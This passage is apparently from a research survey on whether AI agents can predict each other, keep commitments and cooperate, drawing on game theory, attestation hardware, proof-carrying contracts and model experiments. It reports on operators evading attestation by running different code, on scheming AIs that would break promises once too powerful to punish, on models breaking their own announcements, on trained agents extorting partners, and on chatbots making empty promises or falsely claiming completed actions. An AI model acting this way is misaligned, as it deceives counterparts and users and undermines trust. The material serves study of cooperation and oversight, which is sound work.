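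Even a small cost of looking can have a similar effect to errors, since a follower that is sure of the leader's action won't look. Morgan and Várdy (2013) show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard models of competition between firms, any such cost gives the players the same payoffs as if the leader's action were invisible. Commitment is less fragile in the two-action example. If looking costs the follower k, there is an equilibrium in which the leader defects with probability k and the follower looks half the time, cooperating when it doesn't look. The leader still gets 2, but the follower has a reason to look only because the leader sometimes defects.

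Bagwell's problem arises because his follower makes its decision after each observation and can dismiss what it saw. A conditional cooperator programmed to defect on evidence of defection will do so even if the evidence is probably mistaken. If two such agents each misjudge the other with probability ε, each cooperates with probability 1 − ε and has an expected payoff of 2 − ε. An unconditional defector would have an expected payoff of 1 + 2ε against either of them, so the conditional policy is better if ε is below 1/3. Gauthier's threshold gives the same limit when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser. Small errors therefore reduce the gains from cooperation only slightly for agents that keep to their rule after observing each other.

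### The fear of a leak

An agent may cooperate just because it believes that a defection might be detected in time. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a reward r, and being sued costs p. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board first, and the discussion may leak. If a firm believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too, it does better not to sue when

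εp > r.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, an agent gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 if the other agent defects, so it must think that a leak is more than 50% likely. If it lost 20 instead of 2, a leak probability of just over 5% would be enough.

Gauthier's translucent agents reveal their dispositions, whereas a player in Halpern and Pass's theory fears that it will reveal a particular decision. The player needs only a belief about how the other would respond if it changed its own plan. In program equilibrium, it would need to know the other player's program. Requiring only a belief also makes the theory's predictions weaker. Halpern and Pass show that if players can hold any such beliefs, rationality rules out a strategy only when its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can yield as much as 2 and defection as little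 as 1, so rational players may choose either.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses the idea to explain many regularities in how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma and other games. A person who plans to defect may fear that the other player will sense their guilt. This fear can support cooperation even if it is unfounded, but only until the players learn that it is. A leak also has to come before the other player's choice is final, since a program that has already produced its action, for example, can't respond to it.

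### Whether the inspected program is the one that acts

If an operator can show one program and run another, the counterpart's observations depend only on the program shown. The operator can then change the running program in any way without being detected.

Special hardware can close part of this gap. A trusted execution environment is a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. According to *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), it keeps the program's data secret and prevents anyone from altering the program as it runs, even if an attacker controls the operating system. It also provides remote attestation, cryptographic proof to a distant party that specific code is running in a genuine trusted execution environment. For an AI model, the proof can include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the model changes. The paper reports that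 Nvidia's Hopper chips lose at most 7% of their performance in this protected mode.

An agent that has inspected a program can later use the fingerprint to check that it is dealing with the same one. The hardware could also help developers keep their code secret. Schlegel and Sun describe environments in which a buyer's agent examines confidential information and then provably deletes it if there is no sale. Similarly, a checking program could read both agents' code inside the environment, report only whether they would cooperate, and delete the rest.

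Attestation establishes which code is running, but not what that code will do, so the counterpart still has to analyse or test it. Attestation also doesn't cover a prompt or other input that the operator supplies later, unless the attested code fixes or reports that input. And it doesn't ensure that the agent acts on the program's output. An operator could run the attested cooperator, discard its answer and defect instead. To prevent this, the counterpart could accept only messages signed with a key that never leaves the attested environment, or the attested program could make the payment itself.

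The hardware has weaknesses too. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract secrets by observing a program's timing or memory access, or by exploiting the way processors execute instructions ahead of time. An attacker who obtained the key that signs the proofs could forge them. Both agents must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, which brings a third party into their dealings, although the manufacturer only vouches for which code is running and does not judge or punish what the code does.

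## Whether the rule will be kept

Two programs that read each other's code and then run unchanged will follow the rules in that code, but an agent that can reconsider before it acts may break the rule it showed.

### Choosing again after the first move

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, so the second mover sees the first mover's action before choosing its own. The second mover's policy is to copy that action. The first mover has read this policy and knows that the second mover intends to follow it. The first mover therefore expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

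The second mover now gets 2 if it cooperates and 3 if it defects. If it cares only about its payoff and is free to choose again, it defects, and the first mover gets 0. The forecast was right about the second mover's policy but wrong about its choice. If the first mover foresees this, it defects, and both get 1. The second mover would have got 2 if it had been unable to reconsider, so its freedom leaves it 1 worse off.

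Let s be the chance that the second mover keeps to its policy. The first mover expects 2s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if s is above 1/2. If s is 0.4, mutual cooperation would have to be worth more than 2.5 to the first mover. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay on bargaining with AIs that secretly seek power, applies the same reasoning to promises that people make to an AI. If the AI doubts that they will follow through, they have to offer it more. The AI has good reason to doubt them because people have a lot of control over it and can easily mislead it, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out.

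Three things can make the second mover keep to its policy.

| Source of stability | Second mover's options after the first cooperates | What the first mover must know |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot depart from the policy | Cooperate for 2 | That the restriction works |
| Departing would cost it k, which is more than 1 | Cooperate for 2, or defect for 3 − k | That it would really bear the cost |
| It is not disposed to depart | Cooperate for 2, or defect for 3, and it cooperates | What it will be disposed to do when it acts |

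An agent can reliably keep a rule without sharing the other agent's values. A restriction or a penalty works on an agent that cares only about its own payoff. A disposition to keep promises requires the agent to value something else, such as its own honesty, but not to care how the other agent fares.

### The case against trusting an AI's promise

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people should refuse a deal with an AI that is indifferent to what they want but still weak enough to shut down. People would let the AI grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to spend part of the universe's resources on a future they would like, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would not keep that promise.

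They don't expect the AI to have a human sense of honour. Keeping promises benefits people mainly by improving their reputation, and the benefit often comes much later. Natural selection could not easily produce people who keep only the promises that affect their reputation, so it produced a general distaste for cheating. AI training works differently and need not lead to the same result. Human honour also often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as when European powers broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

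The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it, just as nobody can punish a player for cheating in the last round of a repeated game. Even if the AI could bind itself, people could not distinguish a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people in this position to someone considering a used car priced at $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell whether it works should pay only if it is more than 80% likely to work, so honest sellers can lose sales because of dishonest ones.

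The argument about honour shows that we can't infer that AIs will keep promises just because people often do, though some AIs could still be disposed to keep them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if trained to talk like honourable people. They expect an AI to stop doing so as it becomes far more capable, and compare the mature AI to an adult who feels no duty to keep a promise made at the age of four.

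They also think that two superintelligences could make deals by reading each other's minds, and cite the proof-searching programs of Barasz and colleagues as a model. Their practical argument therefore applies only when one party will become too powerful to punish and the other can't predict what that party will become. Neither condition has to hold for two similar agents that complete a small exchange in seconds.

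### Reputation and honour

An agent without a sense of honour may still keep its word to protect its reputation. Reputation does not help with a superintelligence that no longer needs partners, and it works poorly for agents that can easily take on a new identity.

The essay *Honorable AI* describes an agent that would keep a promise even without a penalty for breaking it. The agent never lies, and it can choose to make itself into an agent that will do a particular thing later. When someone offers it a deal in return for a promise, it can accept truthfully only if it will keep the promise. So if it prefers the deal to no deal, it first makes itself into an agent that will keep the promise, and then accepts.

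Such an agent would also solve Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. By then he has nothing to gain by paying. If he would reconsider at that point, the driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. The agent in the essay would pay, as would an agent who follows McClennen's resolute choice.

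*Honorable AI* proposes asking such an AI to stop all attempts to build human-level AI for 1,000 years in exchange for half the universe. The AI would need honour but not human values, and the essay argues that honour is far more common among possible minds. But the essay also gives reasons for doubt. Even people who are normally very honourable might not keep a promise to strange aliens for what feels like a million years. The driver in Parfit's problem is also better at predicting the hitchhiker than people would be at predicting the AI. Training an AI on tests of integrity would, according to the essay, mostly produce AIs that only look honourable. The essay is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about how common honour is, but its proposal also requires people to recognise an honourable AI.

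In experiments, language models have shown no general tendency to do what was announced. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose in private. The models departed from the choices attributed to them in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the researchers had written the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had made themselves.

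In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models write their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, groups of five agents wrote private plans, announced what they would do and then acted. In groups made up only of Claude Opus 4.6, agents never broke an announcement in a game where the lowest effort set everyone's reward, but they broke 61.9% in a game where at least one player had to bear a cost for the group. Depending on the game, GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7% of its announcements, and Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2% and 98.6%. A good record in one kind of deal is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep its word in another.

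Agents sometimes break an announcement without betraying anyone. In a game where diners split the bill, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one. Their average payoff was 2.99, compared with 2.00 at the game's equilibrium. An agent may also misunderstand the terms. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude once proposed cooperation and then defected while its partner cooperated, but in another exchange it described mutual defection as cooperation.

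### Contracts that check every action

An agent's disposition matters less if it can't carry out an action that breaks the agreement. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a system that requires a proof before each action:

1. The parties write a formal contract. Its clauses state what must hold at every moment, and its goal states what the agent must achieve to be paid.
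2. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the payment and any other protected items. The agent can act on the outside world only through the Airlock's tools. The parties use remote attestation to check that the Airlock is running the agreed software.
3. For each action, the agent submits a proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock itself determines what the agent must prove: in every situation consistent with what the agent can see, every possible result of the action satisfies the clauses.
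4. A small checker verifies the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock performs the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.
5. If the agent proves that it has achieved the goal, the Airlock pays it without asking the client. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock refunds the client.

A proof is easy to check even if it is hard to find. The agent has to find it, so the parties have to trust only the simple checker, not whatever found the proof.

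In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels that an agreed AI model rates at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agency's €300 fee is held separately.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. It then books a hotel rated 8 for €900, which leaves €1,100 for the other nights. Later, it receives a fraudulent email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks this too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agent's motives or recognise the fraud.

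Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the checker and the Airlock work correctly, that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do, and that the agent has no other way to act. The Airlock is outside enforcement, although it prevents breaches instead of punishing them. Unlike a strict prover, it does not predict the other party's policy.

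A system that can block forbidden actions still can't make an agent do its work. Holding the payment until the work is done can solve this problem in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the first mover cooperates by depositing a payment, and the second cooperates by doing the work. If the second mover does nothing, the first gets its money back and both get 1. If the second mover does the work, both get 2. The second mover can no longer get 3 by taking the money without working, so it has a reason to work.

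Ciliberto and colleagues also discuss what a proof can't guarantee:

- The contract may not express what the parties want. A travel contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match.
- The AI model that rates hotels may be wrong, or a hotel may write its description to get a better rating.
- A service may behave differently from its description, for example by charging an extra fee.
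- The agent may not find a proof in time, even for an action that would be safe.
- The parties may keep to a contract that harms other people.

The paper does not test how often agents can find the proofs they need, or at what cost.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

The agents in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* negotiated their own terms. Two players crossed a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One began with red chips and the other with blue. Players scored nothing unless they reached the goal, which earned them 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip. On the boards where they depended on each other, each needed two of the other's chips.

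In every condition, the players could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Nothing enforced these promises, and when no contract was available, players failed to honour 32% of them on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Players sometimes failed because they had run out of the right chips.

With a formal contract, the players agreed on a list of squares, and a program transferred a chip whenever a player moved onto one of them. With a natural-language contract, a judge model read the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. If so, the program transferred the chip. Both kinds of contract were therefore enforced, but they recorded the terms differently.

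| On boards where both players needed help | Both reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Formal contract | 79% |
| No contract | 61% |
| Natural-language contract | 46% |

Across all boards, players earned 89% of the highest possible joint score with formal contracts and 77% without contracts. They did worse with natural-language contracts than with none, apparently because they relied too much on an agreement that did not cover everything they needed. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but players needed help with four, so they still had to make further trades. Players with natural-language contracts accepted 0.7 further arrangements per game, compared with 1.4 under formal contracts. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under formal contracts.

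Each of the six models played only against a copy of itself. The experiment therefore shows that enforced terms can help language models cooperate, but not that models from different developers would agree on terms or interpret them the same way.

### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

A sincere agent may still promise something it can't do. For example, a chatbot may promise to remind a user tomorrow, even though it runs only when the user sends a message. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested how often this happens. They gave models 293 requests for things such as reminders, callbacks and later deliveries, and varied the tools the models had.

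Four small open-weight models, given no tools and no information about when they would run, failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have already done something in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%. It also judged all the replies, including its own. It sometimes flagged replies that people considered acceptable, but correcting for all such errors still leaves the small models' failure rate at 31.5% or more.

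A scheduler, a tool for setting up later actions, reduced the small models' failures, but the models still sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. Tang and colleagues also tried three remedies.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can remember | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
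| Also tell it to use the right tool or decline | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check each reply and rewrite the failures | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Rewriting worked best, but it only removed the false promise without setting the reminder. These were requests from users, not deals between agents, but a counterpart can apply the same check to a deal. If it knows which tools an agent has and when the agent will run again, it can tell immediately whether a promise is empty. It can also ask to see the scheduled task before relying on the promise.

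### Changes that nobody intends as a betrayal

An operator may replace an agent's model with a better one after the agent makes a promise but before it must keep it. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of changing what the agent would do in a particular deal. If these chances are independent, the chance that the original policy remains is 53% after six updates and 48% after seven. The first mover in the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma needs this chance to be above 50%, so it should not cooperate if it expects seven updates before the second mover acts.

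New instructions can have the same effect. Suppose a company's agent promises to pay for a service next week, and the company, which may not know about the promise, then tells it to stop all spending. The agent has to either disobey its principal (the person or company it acts for) or break its promise to the supplier.

An agent can act differently in an unfamiliar situation even if its model and instructions stay the same. *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais*, an essay on deals with AIs whose goals conflict with ours, notes that an AI may pursue different goals in different contexts and its goals may drift over time. This matters little if a single copy of the AI can immediately deliver something that people can check, but much more if many copies have to keep a promise for a long time. The essay suggests short deals that the parties renew periodically.

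A counterpart deciding whether to rely on an agent would need to be told about each of these possible changes.

| What may change | What the counterpart would need to be told |
|---|---|
| The model | Which version made the promise, whether the operator will keep using it until the deal is complete, and whether a replacement must honour the promise |
| The instructions | Who can change them, and whether a new instruction can override a promise that someone already relies on |
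| The situation | Which kinds of deals and what stakes the operator has tested, and what the agent does in other cases |

Attestation can confirm which model and instructions are running now, but the operator's assurance that it won't change them is itself a promise. With a proof-carrying contract, changing the model or instructions can't lead to a breach of the clauses, because the Airlock checks every action, whichever agent proposes it. But the new agent may stop working, so a client who needs the work done, not just a refund, still has to know about such changes.

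## Predicting an agent that is learning about you

An agent's policy can also change in response to what the other agent does. Suppose an agent sees its counterpart cooperate in nine of ten rounds, expects more of the same, and defects to get a payoff of 3. If the counterpart is learning too, it has been making its own forecast from the same ten rounds, and the defection leads it to revise that forecast and start defecting. The agent's forecast fitted the first ten rounds, but it fails afterwards because the agent acted on it.

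In one sense a learner still follows a fixed rule, because its strategy specifies what it would do after every possible history of play, including how it would react to what it learns. A program that could read this strategy could treat it like any other code. But an agent that sees only the learner's conduct observes a single history, which the agent's own choices have helped to produce.

No forecasting method works against every counterpart, as Nachbar (1996) shows in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. For any method that estimates, before each round, the chance that the counterpart will cooperate, there is a possible counterpart that cooperates whenever the estimate is 50% or less and defects otherwise. Against this counterpart, the forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round. An agent that hopes to predict its counterpart therefore has to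 start with beliefs that favour some strategies over others, and these beliefs have to suit the counterpart it meets.

### When learners come to predict each other

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players with suitable initial beliefs learn to predict each other. Their players repeat a game forever and know their own payoffs, but not each other's strategies. Each player starts with a probability for each strategy the others might follow, always chooses a best reply to its current beliefs, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, which favours the strategies that made the observed play most likely. Suppose each player gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Each player's forecasts of future play then become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash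 equilibrium of the repeated game.

An agent can learn to predict its counterpart even if it initially gives the counterpart's true strategy only a small probability. Suppose the counterpart plays tit-for-tat, but the agent thinks it is 99% likely to choose by coin toss in every round and 1% likely to play tit-for-tat. Whatever the agent does, tit-for-tat allows only one move in each round, and a coin-tosser makes that move half the time. The odds in favour of tit-for-tat therefore double every round. The agent gives tit-for-tat a probability of 56% after 7 rounds and 91% after 10.

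The theorem also applies when both players are learning, because their beliefs are about complete strategies, which include how the other player learns. But it does not guarantee cooperation. Suppose two agents each start out certain that the other will always defect. Both defect in every round, so both forecasts are perfect, and each agent gets 1 per round. Each may have a strategy of cooperating from then on with anyone who cooperates first, but neither finds this out, because neither ever cooperates. Two learners can therefore predict each other's actions perfectly without learning how the other would respond to different actions, and a responsive policy is useful only if the counterpart knows how it would respond.

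### Where suitable beliefs could come from

Kalai and Lehrer assume the grain of truth. Nachbar asked whether players could satisfy this assumption just by considering a broad set of strategies. Ideally, each player could learn to predict play whenever both strategies come from this set, and each would have a best reply within it. The players would then choose strategies from the set and learn to predict each other.

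Nachbar requires the set to be neutral, so that the choice of set does not build in the answer. The set may not depend on the payoffs, on which player it is for, or on the names of the actions. If it contains a strategy, it must also contain simple variants, such as one that swaps two actions. It may not shrink when a player gets more actions. For every strategy that randomises, it must also contain one that makes a definite choice wherever the first would randomise. The set of all strategies without memory is neutral, for example, and so is the set of all strategies that a finite program can carry out.

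Nachbar proves that in games where neither player has a weakly dominant action, no beliefs can achieve both aims for both players if the players are impatient enough. In some games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this is true however patient they are. For any definite strategy in a neutral set, the set also contains an opposing strategy that makes the first do badly in every round. A player that could learn to predict such an opponent would change its play, so the original strategy was not a best reply. The published version (Nachbar, 1997) puts the result more starkly, saying that each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the theorem to more general conditions.

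The theorem shows only that success is not guaranteed. Players whose beliefs happen to fit each other can still predict and optimise, as they do in any Nash equilibrium, and Nachbar does not claim that failure is likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, also argues that Nachbar asks for too much. Suppose two players gain only if they choose different actions. A counterpart that always matches the other player's action hurts both of them, so no rational counterpart would do this and nobody needs to be able to predict it. When Norman requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play, the impossibility result no longer applies to many coordination games, though it still applies to matching pennies.

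The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma. Norman explains that it applies when the lowest payoff others can hold a player to is higher than the payoff the player can guarantee itself with a single definite action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both payoffs are 1. Suppose two agents each believe that the other cooperates with some fixed but unknown probability in every round. Each agent's best reply is to defect every round, which is one of the strategies the other considers possible, since it means cooperating with probability 0. Both therefore learn to predict each other, and both get 1. Prediction is easy here because neither agent considers that the other might respond to it.

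### Why prediction and best reply can conflict

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that in some games, no beliefs or learning rules enable rational players to predict each other. Its main example is matching pennies with prizes of unknown value. Two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose that winning is worth 1 and losing −1, except that B values winning with tails at 1.04, and only B knows this.

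Let p be B's forecast of the chance that A shows heads. For now, suppose that both players care only about the current round. B expects 1 − 2p from showing heads and 2.04p − 1 from showing tails. These are equal only if

p = 2/4.04, or about 49.5%.

With any other forecast, B shows one side for certain. B's forecast depends on the rounds played so far, so it can take only finitely many values in a given round. It also can't be tailored to B's exact payoffs, because A doesn't know them and so can't act on them. If those payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that a forecast exactly equals the required value is zero. The same is true of A, so both players show a definite side in every round.

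Suppose A is going to show tails. If B forecasts this fairly accurately, B shows heads. But if A forecasts that fairly accurately, A shows heads instead of tails. So at least one of the forecasts must be badly wrong in every round. The players could avoid this only by choosing at random with the right odds, which they have no reason to do unless they are exactly indifferent between heads and tails.

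Foster and Young extend the argument to players who care about the future, which requires a much longer proof. According to the published abstract, forecasts are then substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. The table shows what each theorem covers.

| | Which games | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Lehrer | Infinitely repeated games whose players know their own payoffs | If beliefs are compatible with the actual strategies, forecasts become accurate and play approaches an equilibrium | Where such beliefs come from, and whether the equilibrium is cooperative |
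| Nachbar | Many two-player repeated games, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma | No beliefs over a neutral set guarantee both prediction and a best reply within the set | Players whose beliefs happen to fit, and players who only need to predict optimal play |
| Foster and Young | Two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires players to randomise over all their actions, with small, private random changes to the payoffs | For almost all payoffs, someone never learns to predict, whatever the beliefs and learning rules | Players who can observe more than each other's actions |

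This last theorem barely weakens the case for cooperation, since a zero-sum game offers nothing to cooperate on. Foster and Young also show that if normally distributed random errors are added to the payoffs of any finite game, there is some chance that prediction fails, but this is because large errors occasionally turn the game into one like matching pennies. They add that an outside observer may find that the players' average behaviour approaches the equilibrium odds, even though neither player can predict the other's next move.

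### Agents that predict themselves

An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to its counterpart's actual strategy. This is hard to achieve when the agent considers many possible counterparts. If its beliefs cover every strategy up to some level of complexity, its best reply may exceed that level. A counterpart that chooses its strategy the same way may then play one that the agent's beliefs leave out.

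Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, remove this mismatch in theory. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. An agent can ask a reflective oracle whether a program will cooperate with a probability above some number, even if that program consults the oracle too. The oracle avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the number in the question. Suppose a program asks whether it will cooperate with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. Always answering "yes" would be wrong, and so would always answering "no". But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program cooperates half the time, and neither answer is an error. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle can answer consistently for all programs at once.

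An agent that uses the oracle to forecast others is a program with access to the oracle. So if agents start with beliefs that give every such program some probability, each agent gives some probability to the programs the others actually are, and therefore has a grain of truth about them. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which allows exceptions for sets of payoffs that have zero probability, because the payoffs that programs can specify form such a set.

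*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adds agents that predict their own actions together with the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment but treats its own policy as separate. The paper's embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies both what the agent will do and what it will observe. It starts out uncertain about itself and learns from watching its own choices. Its beliefs about itself and others are therefore linked, so it can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do.

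Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such agents have a grain of truth, they come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the other's. The researchers also construct an ideal agent that meets the grain-of-truth condition. It assigns some probability to every computable universe, more to simpler ones, and uses a reflective oracle. Such an equilibrium need not be cooperative, and because it is subjective, the agents may be wrong about how similar they are.

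These proofs cover only ideal agents, which use a reflective oracle that no real computer can consult. Meulemans and colleagues point out that today's language models, like their agents, use a single model to predict both actions and observations. But this similarity is only an analogy, and the proofs don't extend to trained networks, whose implicit beliefs may contain no grain of truth about the agents they meet.

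### Inferring a partner's type

An agent has an easier task if it needs to distinguish only a few kinds of counterpart. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed one called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of

own payoff + B × the other's payoff,

where B is the probability it gives to the other being a Reciprocator too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the Reciprocator cooperates if B is above 1/2. It starts with B at exactly 1/2, which would leave it tossing a coin in the first round. In one of the paper's own examples, a player can pay 1 to give the other 3. The threshold is then 1/3, and a Reciprocator starts by giving.

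To update B, the Reciprocator works out what each kind of player would have done. Suppose Bob is a Reciprocator who thinks that Alice is a Reciprocator with probability 50%, Selfish with 25% and Altruistic with 25%. Players accidentally take the wrong action 2.5% of the time. If Alice moves first and keeps her money, which only a Selfish player would do on purpose, Bob will think she is 93% likely to be Selfish and 5% likely to be a Reciprocator.

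If Bob had kept his own money first, he would interpret the same action by Alice differently. A Reciprocator would have concluded that Bob was probably Selfish and would have refused to give, so Bob would raise the probability that Alice is a Reciprocator to 66%. To make this inference, he has to consider what Alice believes about him.

Predicting an agent that is learning about you could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. The Reciprocator avoids this by assuming that both players have seen the same events and know that they have. Each can then infer the other's beliefs by working out what an outside observer would conclude from those events.

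Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the design in simulated populations of ten players, in which more successful types spread. Every decision had different costs and benefits. With accidents at 2.5%, Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met for at least three decisions, while Selfish players prevailed in shorter relationships. With nine decisions per pair, Reciprocators withstood accident rates up to about 30%. They also succeeded when each pair met only once, if enough other players were watching. They then tolerated accident rates above 20% but lost to Selfish players when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions. Misperceptions do more harm because they violate the assumption that everyone has seen the same thing.

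The Reciprocator also did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat and other simple strategies. Cooperation among those strategies broke down when accident rates exceeded 10%, but the Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate. The more evidence the Reciprocator has that its partner is also a Reciprocator, the more readily it dismisses a defection as an accident.

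These results support the idea that agents can learn enough about each other from conduct, but they don't clearly show cooperation without shared values. Two Reciprocators may want different things for themselves, yet each comes to care about the other's payoff once it recognises the other's type. The designers also supplied the grain of truth, because the Reciprocator's initial beliefs covered every type in its tournament. The Selfish player in the varied games considered only the current decision. A self-interested player that planned ahead could cooperate until a large enough prize came along, and would be harder for the Reciprocator to recognise.

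### Training against varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, let agents learn for themselves how to infer their partners' behavior. The agents cared only about their own rewards and played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma per episode. (The paper's payoffs are 1 lower than the ones used here, so the figures below add the 1 back.) Each agent was a small sequence model, a neural network that takes the history so far as input. It could use this history to adapt to a partner within an episode, and training changed its weights between episodes.

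Each learning agent spent half its episodes with another learning agent. In the other half, its partner followed a fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. Weis and colleagues compared this setup with two controls, running each with ten random seeds.

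| Training | Where learning agents ended up |
|---|---|
| Varied partners, whose identity the agent must infer | Cooperation |
| Varied partners, whose identity the agent learns at the start | Defection |
| Other learning agents only | Defection |

Agents did worse when they knew more about their partners. This happened because the information about another learning agent was only a label, which did not reveal its policy. An agent with this label no longer had to work out whom it was facing, so it could defect against all learners without adapting to any of them. Its partner then had nothing to gain by cooperating.

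Weis and colleagues studied in stages how agents come to cooperate. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during an episode and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first.

Extortion means rewarding a partner's cooperation just enough to keep the partner cooperating, while taking a larger share. Suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Over a long game, the partner averages 1.2 by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so a partner that adapts well will cooperate. The extorter then averages

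0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4,

which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. The extorter is responsive, but its difference of 60 percentage points is only slightly above the 50 needed to make cooperation pay. Extortion also requires a partner that adapts. An agent that always defects gives an extorter nothing.

In the last stage, two extorters trained against each other. Each faced a partner that rewarded cooperation and could still adapt within an episode, so both cooperated more as the episode went on. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and the agents moved from mutual extortion towards full cooperation. The mixed training combines these stages. Partway through it, the agents tried to extort each other early in an episode and cooperated more later, but they mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate.

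Weis and colleagues used two training methods. In the first, a model predicts the agent's own actions along with its partner's moves and the rewards, as an embedded Bayesian agent would. It simulates the next 15 rounds and favours the actions that turn out better. The second, a standard method called A2C, reinforces actions that earn more than expected. Both led to cooperation in the mixed training, so agents don't need to predict their own actions to reach cooperation. A2C was less reliable when two extorters trained together, and some pairs later fell back into defection. The A2C extorter had also earned more against its frozen partner, about 2.25 per round compared with about 1.9 for the first method.

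This is good evidence that selfish learners can reach cooperation without anyone programming them to reciprocate. It is weaker evidence about strangers, because the learning agents trained together, whereas agents from separate developers may have learned to expect different partners. The agents also needed many rounds to learn about and influence each other, so the result doesn't apply to a single encounter. Even in a long game, a more capable agent might count the rounds and defect near the end.

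### Policies written in reply to other policies

An agent would not need to infer a partner's policy from its conduct if it could take that policy as an input. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why this is impractical for neural networks. A network may have billions of weights, and a network large enough to read them would be larger still, and so harder for another network to read. The weights also describe behaviour poorly, since rearranging a network's hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does.

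Lin and colleagues instead write each policy as ordinary source code. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the other agent's code and writes a program in reply. It then revises this program using error messages and scores from test games. The two agents take turns replying to each other's latest program.

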